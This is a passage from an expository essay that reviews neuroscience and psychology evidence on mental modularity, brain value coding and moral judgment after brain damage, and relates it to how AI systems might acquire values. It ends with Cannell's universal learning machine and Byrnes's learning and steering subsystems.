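Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, reasoned that if people have a dedicated mechanism for detecting cheats, they should detect them equally well when their general mental resources are busy. They had 281 students read either the exchange story or the plain one, then asked some of them to remember a pattern of four dots while choosing cards. The memory task made performance worse on the plain version and had no detectable effect on the exchange version. In an earlier experiment, scores on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers correlated 0.38 with performance on the plain version and 0.16 on the exchange version. With about 55 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the memory experiment is the better evidence. But understanding a story is also fairly effortless, and the students had finished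 reading before they saw the dots, so the result shows that the exchange version is easy but not which mechanism makes it easy.

### A patient who missed cheats

Brain damage offers a test that depends less on how healthy people interpret a puzzle. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, studied a man they call R.M. A bicycle accident at 25 damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes, and the front of his temporal lobes. It also cut off the main input to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides of his brain.

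R.M. attempted card puzzles about exchanges, such as borrowing a car on condition of filling the tank, and about precautions, such as wearing a safety mask when working with toxic chemicals. The 37 healthy people in the comparison group averaged 69.8 percent on exchanges and 71.0 percent on precautions. R.M. scored a normal 70 percent on precautions but only 38.9 percent on exchanges. This 31-point gap was about 2.6 standard deviations from the comparison group's average gap. Two other patients with extensive damage to overlapping areas showed no such gap, so the amount of damage does not explain R.M.'s result.

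This is good evidence against the view that one mechanism handles both kinds of rule in the same way, but it comes from one person. Neuropsychologists trust a *double dissociation* more, in which one patient loses the first ability and keeps the second while another patient shows the opposite pattern. With only one patient, the failed task may just have been harder for a damaged brain. Stone and colleagues made this explanation less likely by matching the puzzles closely and showing that R.M.'s errors were not on the puzzles healthy people found hardest. They still said that a patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen the case considerably.

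R.M. also had other social difficulties. He scored 80 percent on a test of noticing when someone has unintentionally said something hurtful, while the two comparison patients scored 100. He was worse than they were at recognizing words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine", though he recognized words for parts of the body perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that problems with social exchange never seem to occur alone. R.M. may have lost part of a broader ability to understand people, which is needed to detect cheats but not to notice a missing safety mask. That ability would still be specialized, but for a much larger subject than cheating. Its loss would also fit the relevance account, since someone who is poor at imagining what others intend may not find a potential cheat especially relevant.

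### Faces and language

Selective losses are much clearer in perception. Some people with brain damage lose color vision or the ability to see motion. Others can no longer recognize faces, though they can still recognize most objects and identify a friend by voice. In 1997, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described the opposite case, a man called C.K. who could barely recognize objects or read after a head injury but recognized upright faces normally. Together, these two kinds of patient make it hard to argue that faces are just harder to recognize than other objects.

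The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds strongly to faces, but in car experts and bird experts it also responds to cars and birds. It may therefore be specialized for telling apart similar members of a familiar category, with faces being the category that almost everyone knows well. The region is specialized on either account, but the evidence from brains and behaviour does not settle whether it is specialized for faces or for this broader task.

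The best recent evidence for specialization beyond the senses concerns language. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues at MIT identify language areas separately in each person, usually by comparing the person's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading lists of made-up words. These areas lie mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. According to *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks*, they respond to speech and writing in many languages but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. Damage to them impairs language but not other kinds of thinking.

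Activity in the brain's language areas depends little on what people are doing with the language. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026), 52 people read sentences and lists of nonwords under six conditions, from reading passively to answering questions about meaning. Comparing responses to sentences and nonwords identified the same areas within each person under all six conditions, although the areas' exact positions differed between people. Responses were somewhat stronger when a task required more thought about meaning.

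The same experiment tracked a second set of areas, the *multiple-demand network*, which is active during many difficult tasks. It responded to both sentences and nonwords when people had a task to do. An earlier study of 481 people, described in *The neural correlates of novel versus familiar metaphors in healthy young adults*, found that this network responded strongly when people had to judge sentences but not when they only read or listened. The network supports working memory and control of attention, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* notes that it does not do the core work of language, such as finding words or building sentence structure. The network does sometimes help when speech is hard to make out. The human brain thus has both a specialized network for language and a general one for demanding tasks.

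Fedorenko, Hope Kean and colleagues then examined whether logical reasoning uses the language network. They scanned 29 healthy adults during reasoning tasks, and PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* reports that the language areas were not engaged. They also tested people whose language was severely impaired by brain damage, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language* reports that these people could still reason well. These findings count against Carruthers's suggestion that language joins the outputs of different modules into one thought, because if only language could do this, losing it should have done more harm. He could reply that the patients had learned language long before they lost it, or that logic puzzles do not require the kind of combining he had in mind.

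In an unexpected result, the multiple-demand network was active in the scans when people worked out a rule from examples, but did not seem to take part when they judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, according to the McGovern Institute, where the team works. Kean (2026) lists a preprint titled *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*. If this finding holds up, some reasoning has machinery specialized for a form of argument rather than for an ancestral problem such as choosing a mate. Such a network would be domain-general in subject matter, because it would handle premises about anything. It would count as modular on Barrett and Kurzban's account only if a restriction to inputs of a certain form is enough.

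Thinking about other people may also have machinery of its own. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* mapped each person's networks separately and found one frontal and parietal network that responded to increasing demands on working memory, regardless of the material. Three neighboring networks did not, and they differed from one another in their responses to sentences, to other people's thoughts, and to remembering or imagining events. So specialization extends beyond Fodor's input systems, such as vision, to judging what someone else believes. None of these scans tested encapsulation, however, and a network can specialize in other people's thoughts while drawing on everything a person knows about those people.

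### Evidence for shared machinery

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. We wouldn't expect this if each ability had its own independent machinery. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and Charles Spearman explained it in 1904 by a single general factor. The multiple-demand network is an obvious candidate for a brain system behind this pattern, because studies have linked it to performance on unfamiliar problems.

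Modules that share parts would produce the same correlations. Suppose scores on a vocabulary test and a mental-rotation test are each the sum of three components, which vary independently and by equal amounts between people. If the tests share no components, their scores are uncorrelated. If they share one, the correlation is one third, and if they share two, it is two thirds. Carruthers allows modules to share parts, so the positive manifold does not refute his view. It is evidence against modules with entirely separate machinery, and the more parts the modules share, the less his view differs from a belief in general machinery.

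Brain scans provide direct evidence that different kinds of tasks share brain regions. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that most regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, take part in tasks from several domains. He uses the term *neural reuse* for the way circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose acquire others. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, was long known as the centre of speech production, but it also helps people recognize actions, put them in order and imagine moving. *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* found that part of this area is active during both language tasks and other tasks.

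Some of the overlap may arise because many studies average scans across a group, even though the language areas are in slightly different places in different people. If one person's language area lies just in front of a general-purpose area and another person's lies just behind it, the averaged map will show a single region that seems to do both. Fedorenko's person-by-person method was designed to avoid this, and it finds language areas and multiple-demand areas side by side within Broca's area. Anderson's claim is probably too strong for such areas, but more plausible for the frontal and parietal regions that respond to every kind of difficulty.

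Reuse also affects localization more than it affects modularity. Anderson himself says that a system can be domain-specific and encapsulated without having its own brain region, much as Samuels's subroutines can run on a shared computer. An ability may therefore be functionally distinct but impossible to remove without affecting others.

### Specialized parts that experience builds

A brain region can be specialized for a task it did not evolve to do, although Fodor expected modules to develop on an innate schedule and people often take specialization as a sign of evolutionary design. Literate adults have a patch in the left visual cortex, the *visual word form area*, that responds strongly to written words and is in roughly the same place whatever script they use. Evolution cannot have produced a region for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and for most of that time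 few people could read.

In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better people read, the more strongly this area responded to written words. The effect also appeared in those who learned as adults, so it does not depend on learning to read in childhood. In people who could not read, the same area responded to other things, including faces.

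In 2016, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scanning children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The pattern of connections between brain areas at five predicted where each child's word area would appear. Inherited wiring seems to make one place suitable, and practice then specializes it.

Face areas appear to need experience as well, at least in monkeys. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on three macaques raised by human caretakers who wore masks, so that the animals saw no faces. Normal macaques develop patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces, but these three did not. They did develop patches for hands, which they had seen constantly. Three animals are a small sample, and their upbringing was abnormal in other ways. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that people blind from birth had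 face-selective responses in the usual region when they felt 3D-printed faces, which is evidence that seeing is not essential. The two results are compatible because blind people still experience faces through touch and conversation. Together they suggest that connections determine where a face area can form, and that some kind of experience with faces is necessary for it to form.

Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibers from the eye grew into the relay that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and these cells formed a similar but less orderly map. In an experiment published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to use the normal side to go to one spout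 for a light and another for a sound. Then they flashed a light where only the rewired side could detect it. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently experienced the signal as sight, although the auditory cortex was processing it.

A patch of cortex can therefore take on a job very different from its usual one if it receives different input early enough. The brain is still not a blank slate, since the ferrets' rewired vision was less sharp than normal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that particular genes affect the normal development of cortical structures. The rewiring results are also compatible with massive modularity, because Carruthers and others do not require modules to be innate. But they remove one popular argument for it, since a specialized region in an adult brain is weak evidence that evolution built a mechanism for that purpose. They also show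 that a general learning process can produce specialized parts, so it is reasonable to look for such parts in trained neural networks.

### Why brain training rarely spreads

Training offers another way to look for general machinery. If all thinking relied on the same machinery, and practice could strengthen it, then practicing one task should improve performance at everything. Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, to tasks similar to the one a person practiced, from *far transfer*, to tasks that have little in common with it. For someone who practiced a memory game, better scores on a new memory game would be near transfer, and better grades in mathematics would be far transfer.

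Reviews have found near transfer but little far transfer. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved on memory tasks like the ones they had practiced. But there was no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the comparison group also did some activity, which gave both groups reason to expect improvement. Daniel Simons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in a review of the studies that brain-training companies cite. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses and found that far transfer was close to zero once they allowed for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

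These findings count against the muscle analogy, but a mind can have general machinery that practice does not strengthen. Someone who spends a month remembering strings of digits may learn to group them into dates, which is useless for remembering faces. In Samuels's terms, the practice adds a book to the library without changing the reader. Years of schooling seem to do more than a few weeks of games. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. But schooling teaches many skills at once, so the gain may come from many near transfers.

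### Reasoning and deciding

The evidence for specialization is strong in perception and language, moderate for thinking about other people, and weak for the reasoning and decision-making that massive modularity was meant to explain. The cheat detector is the best-studied candidate in that last group, but more than thirty years of experiments have not shown that it is distinct from ordinary comprehension or from a wider understanding of people. Fodor's division between specialized input systems and general central systems fits these findings better than massive modularity does, although specialization extends further beyond the senses than he proposed.

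R.M.'s case suggests that decision-making is not entirely general. His verbal IQ of 92 and nonverbal IQ of 102 were normal, and he planned and calculated without difficulty. Yet he had trouble making his own financial decisions, and his family said he did not realize when someone was taking advantage of him. Stone and colleagues add that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala often fall for scams and enter exploitative relationships. Evidently, a brain injury can leave someone unable to look after their own interests while sparing much of their general intelligence.

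## Does the human brain keep its values in one place?

R.M.'s injury damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, an area that many neuroscientists believe works out how much things are worth. If they are right, an observer might be able to read how much a person wants something from one part of the brain, and perhaps change how much they want it.

The idea comes from economics. To choose between an apple and a movie ticket, a person could place both on a single scale and take whichever ranks higher. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make such choices, call the scale a *common currency* and a good's place on it its "subjective value". Subjective value is narrower than a value in the sense of a lasting tendency to pursue or avoid something. A monkey may value juice all its life but place little subjective value on one more drop after a long drink.

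### The case for a site of valuation

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex while the monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Such choices reveal how much a monkey values one juice relative to the other. If a monkey is equally happy with two drops of apple juice or one drop of grape, a drop of grape is worth two drops of apple to it, so it should take three drops of apple over one of grape.

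Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three kinds of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex. In this example, "offer value" cells would signal the worth of one of the juices on offer, 3 for the apple or 2 for the grape, regardless of which one the monkey took. "Chosen value" cells would signal the worth of the juice it took, and "taste" cells would signal only that it took apple. The signals stayed the same when the juices swapped sides. A cell that tracked apple juice also responded to it the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water.

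Someone who valued goods on a fixed scale of this kind would choose consistently, never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made such circular choices between foods more often than a matched comparison group.

In later experiments the goods also differed in delay, probability or the effort they required, and neurons in the area tracked their overall worth. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons tracked that trade too. In scans of people, activity related to worth appeared in or near the same area for money, food and electric shocks, and for imaginary choices in which people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of saving them.

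Electrical stimulation provides causal evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe an earlier experiment in which their group stimulated this area while monkeys looked at offers of juice. The current biased choices toward the juice whose worth varied more widely in that session. This makes sense because the neurons adjust their firing to the range of offers. Suppose cells for grape juice use 20 extra spikes to cover a range of 10 units of worth, while cells for apple juice use 20 to cover a range of 5. If the current adds two spikes to every cell, the apparent worth of the grape juice rises by one unit and that of the apple juice by half a unit.

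In the 2022 experiment, the current was much weaker and did not change the exchange rate between the juices. It made choices less consistent when it was applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, but not during the first. The area therefore seems to help compare offers as well as assess them.

These experiments show that researchers can read the worth of a juice from the orbitofrontal cortex, at least in a simple task, and can shift choices by intervening there. They do not show that a monkey's liking for grape juice is separable. The current reached cells for both juices at once, and it acted like activation steering, which pushes behavior for as long as it lasts. In a WashU Medicine announcement, Padoa-Schioppa suggested that the same circuit underlies choices between political candidates and decisions about whom to marry. That may be true, but people choosing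 a spouse weigh many things that don't arise in a choice between juices.

### Choosing without a common currency

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain usually computes worth at all. They point out that neural activity can correlate with worth without encoding it. Animals attend more to a better offer and move more vigorously to get it, so a neuron that responds to attention or vigor will also correlate with worth.

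Neurons that only encode which juice is offered can appear to encode how much the monkey values it. Suppose a cell fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three juices. Of the six orders the rates can fall in, one matches the monkey's preferences and another reverses them, so a third of such cells would seem to track value, with firing that either rises or falls as value increases. Recordings from the area include both kinds of cell, but most of the recorded cells do not track value.

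Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode amounts on a common scale, two offers of 0.1 milliliters, shown together for the first time, should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.2 milliliters. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

They also argue that people and animals can choose well without a common scale. Someone looking for an apartment might compare rents, take the cheaper place if the difference is large, and consider size only if it is small. A swarm of bees can choose a new home even though each scout checks only three or four of about twenty relevant features, and judges those poorly. Scouts that like a site recruit others until one site wins. A researcher who recorded a scout's signals would find that they correlated with the site's quality, although no bee had calculated that quality. As *Incomparability and Incommensurability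 in Choice* (2023) notes, simple rules like these can predict the same choices as a common scale, so brain activity may correlate with an option's worth even when nothing in the brain compares options on such a scale.

A learner can also acquire good behavior without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens its tendency to repeat any action that turns out better than expected may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and always choose the third action. It gets as much juice as possible, but nobody could tell from those four numbers that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first. This learner resembles Agent B, whose stored instructions led it to the cheese without recording what cheese was worth.

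Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which people seem to have learned this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one, which they were used to choosing, even though it was clearly worse on a common scale.

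Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies to such arguments by distinguishing a common currency for making decisions from one for learning. Even the learner with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 needed some way to score outcomes during training, and if outcomes differed in kind, it would have had to weigh juice against effort or pain. It may therefore once have had a readable scale that it no longer needs.

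Hayden and Niv are right that correlation is weak evidence, for much the same reason that a successful probe is weak evidence about a language model. The stimulation experiments provide stronger evidence. A current that merely distracted the monkeys would have no obvious reason to favor whichever juice had the wider range, so a value signal better explains choices between juices. But that signal may be less unified than Padoa-Schioppa proposed. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave monkeys options with several attributes, each shown by a separate cue, and tracked where they looked. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. Someone who read those neurons at a single moment could easily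 mistake the monkey's valuation of one attribute for its valuation of the whole option.

### What happens when researchers disable the area

If the brain needs the orbitofrontal cortex to work out how much options are worth, disabling it should disrupt choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by shutting down the equivalent area in mice, using light to activate cells that suppress their neighbors. In seven mice choosing between different amounts of water and sugar water, the rate at which they traded one drink for the other varied erratically, and their choices became less consistent. The same light had no effect on three mice that lacked the protein that makes those cells respond to light.

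Experiments in rats gave the opposite result. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, disabled the middle part of the area in six rats as they chose between flavored pellets. The average exchange rate changed by 0.3 percent, and the experiment could have detected a change of about 10 percent. The treatment had evidently worked, because it disrupted another task in which rats had to work harder for each successive reward. The same laboratory had already disabled the outer part, which also didn't affect choices between pellets.

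The species studied does not explain the conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region deeper in the brain, the dorsomedial striatum, to perform the study's task.

Practice may explain some of it. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, report that well-trained rats made familiar choices normally without the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex. But when experimenters fed them one kind of pellet beforehand, rats with this part disabled didn't adjust their choices as rats usually do. They also took longer to settle on a preference between two familiar pellets they had never seen together.

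Zhou and colleagues conclude that the area mainly represents how a task works, and that the brain uses this representation to calculate worth when it has no ready answer. They cite an experiment in which rats needed the area to learn that one neutral signal went with another, before any reward had appeared. The stimulation results are compatible with this view, because false signals from an area can cause errors in the rest of the brain even if the rest could work without that area.

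Removing the area does not remove the animal's likes and dislikes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai themselves report that damage to its central part leaves basic food preferences intact. The animal mainly loses the ability to revise how much it values a particular food after eating its fill of it. Hunger and thirst, which depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem, still affect how much it eats and drinks.

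Even updating how much something is worth depends on more than one pathway in the brain. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* (2024), researchers silenced two connections from the orbitofrontal cortex in macaques. With the connection to the caudate nucleus (part of the striatum) silenced, the monkeys had trouble learning from direct experience that an item's worth had changed. With the connection to the thalamus silenced, they had trouble inferring the change from the rules of the task. This is good evidence that these two ways of updating worth are separable from each other, but it doesn't show that any particular value is separable from the rest of the mind.

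Other areas carry similar signals. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found that neurons in the amygdala combined the size of a reward with its probability in a way that matched each monkey's preferences. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites recordings from many brain regions that reflect the value of offered and chosen goods. The brain may therefore hold several copies of this information, as the maze-solving network did, and this might be another reason Gardner's rats chose normally.

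### A map of activity across the mouse brain

Most of these experiments examined areas that researchers already suspected were involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among neuroscience laboratories, instead recorded from almost the whole brain while mice performed one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The 699 probes covered 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 separate signal sources. Some of these were clusters of neurons, and 75,708 met strict criteria for being single cells.

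Each mouse turned a small wheel to center a pattern that appeared, sometimes very faintly, on the left or right of a screen. It got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a mistake. Meshulam and colleagues then asked which brain areas carried information about the pattern, the mouse's choice, the feedback and the movement of the wheel.

Information about the pattern was the most restricted. With other factors controlled for, 0.5 percent of neurons responded to which side the pattern was on, many of them in visual areas. About 4 percent signaled the coming choice in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, and these neurons lay in many parts of the brain, including the hindbrain and cerebellum. A classifier could read the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 areas in the main analysis. Activity in nearly all of the areas was enough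 for it to tell whether the mouse had just received water or noise.

Meshulam and colleagues caution that this signal may partly or mainly reflect licking, so it might not show that the whole brain registers reward. Mice lick when water arrives but not when they hear the noise. During rewards, many areas showed a rhythm of about ten cycles per second, closely related to the licking. To separate reward from licking, they suggest recording from mice that make the same movements when no longer thirsty, or stimulating the brain's dopamine system so that the animal gets the reward signal without anything to lick.

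The map is strong evidence that more than a few areas take part in a decision, but it is weaker evidence about where the mouse's liking for water resides. Every reward was the same size and kind, so the task could not reveal a common scale for comparing rewards, and recordings alone cannot show which areas the mouse needs to make a decision. Meshulam and colleagues mention earlier studies in which silencing an area that seemed to be involved in a decision had little effect on behavior. An observer can tell from activity throughout the brain that something good has just happened, or that the mouse is drinking, but not what else the mouse would pursue.

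### Moral judgment after brain damage

Choosing between juices involves only simple likes and dislikes. Human morality is a better comparison for an AI's honesty or its reluctance to harm people, and the best-known evidence comes from damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

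In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. They compared the patients with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. Thirteen of the scenarios set a direct, personal harm against a greater good. In one, the only way to keep soldiers from finding a hidden group of people is to smother one's own crying baby. The six patients approved of such acts more often than either comparison group.

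Their intelligence and logical reasoning were otherwise normal, and they knew the usual social and moral rules. They gave ordinary answers to non-moral scenarios and to moral scenarios in which the harm was less personal. They also rejected personal harms that served only selfish ends, such as abandoning a baby to avoid raising it.

The patients therefore still objected to killing after the injury, but that objection seems to have carried less weight when many lives were at stake. They also showed less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than healthy people do, so the injured region does not serve just one moral value.

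No single value accounts for all the changes that followed the damage. In another 2007 study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients with similar damage play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, although each refusal cost them money, so the damage had not made them coolly calculating. Young and colleagues reported in 2010 that such patients also judge failed attempts to harm someone more leniently.

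These cases also show why testing a person's moral knowledge is a poor way to find out their values. Koenigs's patients would have answered questions about moral rules normally, and an examiner could have wrongly predicted that their judgments would be normal too.

Damage in infancy may have a different effect. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole without apparent guilt, and unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the region may help children acquire moral knowledge that other parts of the brain then store. If so, losing the region in adulthood would not erase that knowledge.

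### Are there modules for moral values?

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that morality has specialized parts, a view that became known as moral foundations theory. In essays published in 2004 and 2007, they argued that people are born ready to develop certain moral intuitions, and by 2007 they counted five groups of these intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. They proposed that each group evolved to meet a recurring problem, such as protecting children or avoiding disease.

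Haidt and Joseph borrowed their idea of a module from Sperber. In his account, an inborn "learning module" can produce many narrower ones as a child grows up, and it can respond to things it did not evolve for. A readiness to respond to one's own child's distress might later extend to injured strangers or baby seals. This would explain why cultures share moral themes but disagree about cases. Haidt and Joseph did not insist that modules be encapsulated, and the subtitle of their 2007 essay includes the tentative phrase "perhaps even modules".

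The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that moral foundations theory had little support from neuroscience or genetics, and that its notion of a module was too loose to explain much. The objection is fair with regard to the brain. Surveys can show that people's opinions on loyalty go together and differ from their opinions on fairness, but learned moral knowledge could produce the same pattern.

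*Where in the Brain Is Morality? Everywhere and Maybe Nowhere*, a 2012 review by Young and James Dungan, found no brain region or system that handles morality alone. Moral judgments use many processes, including emotion and reasoning about other people's thoughts, and these occupy regions all over the brain. For example, a region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes helps people work out what others believe. When Young and colleagues disrupted it with magnetic pulses in a 2010 experiment, people judged failed attempts to cause harm more leniently. Disrupting a region that doesn't specialize in morality can thus change a moral judgment, because the judgment depends on knowing what the person intended.

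More recent scans suggest that different moral values still produce distinct patterns of brain activity. In 2023, Frederic Hopp, René Weber and colleagues scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of wrongdoing. Violations of every moral foundation activated brain areas used for thinking about other people more than breaches of convention did. But a finer analysis distinguished the foundations by patterns of activity spread across the cortex, and responses to them varied with participants' political views.

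Researchers can therefore tell from brain activity which foundation a description concerns, though the foundation does not appear to be localized. Some of the difference between patterns may reflect the topics, since stories about betrayal feature groups and stories about impurity feature bodies. The link with politics is some evidence that the patterns also reflect what participants care about. Scans cannot show whether someone could remove one foundation and keep the others, but the overlap suggests this would be difficult. Cutting out the areas that respond to disloyalty would probably also damage a patient's ability to understand what other people are thinking.

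## Can a general learning system get its values from a separate part?

Hunger and thirst survive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex because they depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some researchers see this as part of a general pattern in which one large system learns nearly everything a person knows and can do, while a small and mostly innate one supplies the drives. A mind like this could have a separate source of values even if it had no innate modules for reasoning.

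### The universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasts two views of the mind. According to evolved modularity, the view of Cosmides and Tooby, genes specify much of the mind's machinery. According to the universal learning machine hypothesis, genes supply only a learning algorithm, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a small stock of simple circuits, and experience produces the rest. An adult brain would still contain specialized parts, but they would have become specialized through learning.

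Cannell thought the choice between evolved modularity and general learning mattered for AI. He said the "sequences", the founding essays of the website Less Wrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, were based on evolved modularity. If human thought depends on many innate mechanisms, an AI that lacks them will probably think very differently from us. But if human thought comes mostly from general learning, an AI that learns from similar data may end up with a similar mind.

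As evidence, Cannell cited the rewired ferrets and blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Scans published in 2011 showed that these people process the echoes largely in cortex that normally handles vision. He also pointed to deep learning, in which simple algorithms had begun to master images, speech and video games. This evidence supports the idea that the cortex is flexible, but it has less bearing on drives, which Cannell himself considered partly innate. In his example, babies are born with simple taste preferences, which the brain refines using feedback from digestion until some adults enjoy coffee and beer.

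Cannell concluded that developers should control an AI mainly through its training to make it safe. They could raise AIs in simulated worlds, starting with worlds that contain no computers, and move a design to more realistic worlds only if it behaved well. The test fails if the AI knows it is in a simulation. This plan does not suit a language model, which reads about computers and AI testing during pretraining. Cannell left open how an AI would acquire good values in such a world, and suggested studying how people acquire theirs.

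Some readers objected that the brain's layout is too consistent for a universal learner. The same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and the left and right hemispheres differ in the same ways. In artificial networks, a given job usually ends up in different units when training starts from different random weights. One reader argued that brains should vary just as much if learning alone shaped them. The same reader asked why people with face blindness often never fully overcome it, if another region could take over.

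Cannell replied that wiring determines location. The region that gets signals from the eyes becomes visual, and each function develops where its connections work best. When the reader pointed out that the visual cortex is at the back of the head, far from the eyes, Cannell answered that visual signals first pass through a relay in the middle of the brain, so moving the visual cortex forward would not shorten the wiring. Saygin's finding that a child's brain connections predict where the reading area will form supports his claim that wiring determines location. His answer on face blindness is weaker. He said that people often recover from brain damage by relearning, which is true but does not explain why some people don't recover.

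Another reader suggested a compromise that combines a flexible cortex with strong innate biases. Cannell already partly agreed, since he accepted that the brainstem is mostly innate and credited it with abilities such as a newborn horse's walking. But he did not explain in detail how innate circuits could influence desires that involve learned ideas.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that the brain has two parts, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He describes them in *Two subsystems*, part of a series he began in 2022 and revised in 2026. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It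 follows innate rules, such as producing goosebumps in the cold or making food more rewarding when the body is short of it.

The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and other signals. On this account, people and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining social status. Byrnes admits this example is oversimplified.

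Innate rules are hard to connect to learned ideas. The steering subsystem has its own senses, so a mouse's brainstem can detect a dark shape expanding overhead and make the mouse run before the mouse has learned anything about hawks. The subsystem cannot rely on the visual cortex for this, because the cortex forms its own patterns as it learns and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a hawk. The same obstacle applies to debt, popularity and friendship, which people nevertheless care about.

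Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he calls "Thought Assessors". Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps or tears, using whatever activity in the learning subsystem turns out to be informative. They take part in a cycle:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go upstairs and get my sweater".
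2. The Thought Assessors predict which innate reactions will follow, and one of them predicts how good or bad things will be overall.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from its own senses and rates the thought.
4. A thought with a good rating persists and can guide action. A thought with a bad rating fades, and the cortex produces another.
5. When the innate reaction arrives, the Thought Assessors correct their predictions, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts that get good ratings.

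The first time someone puts on the sweater, the warmth itself is rewarding. After that, the thought of the sweater predicts warmth, so it gets a good rating before anything pleasant has happened. That rating keeps the person climbing the stairs.

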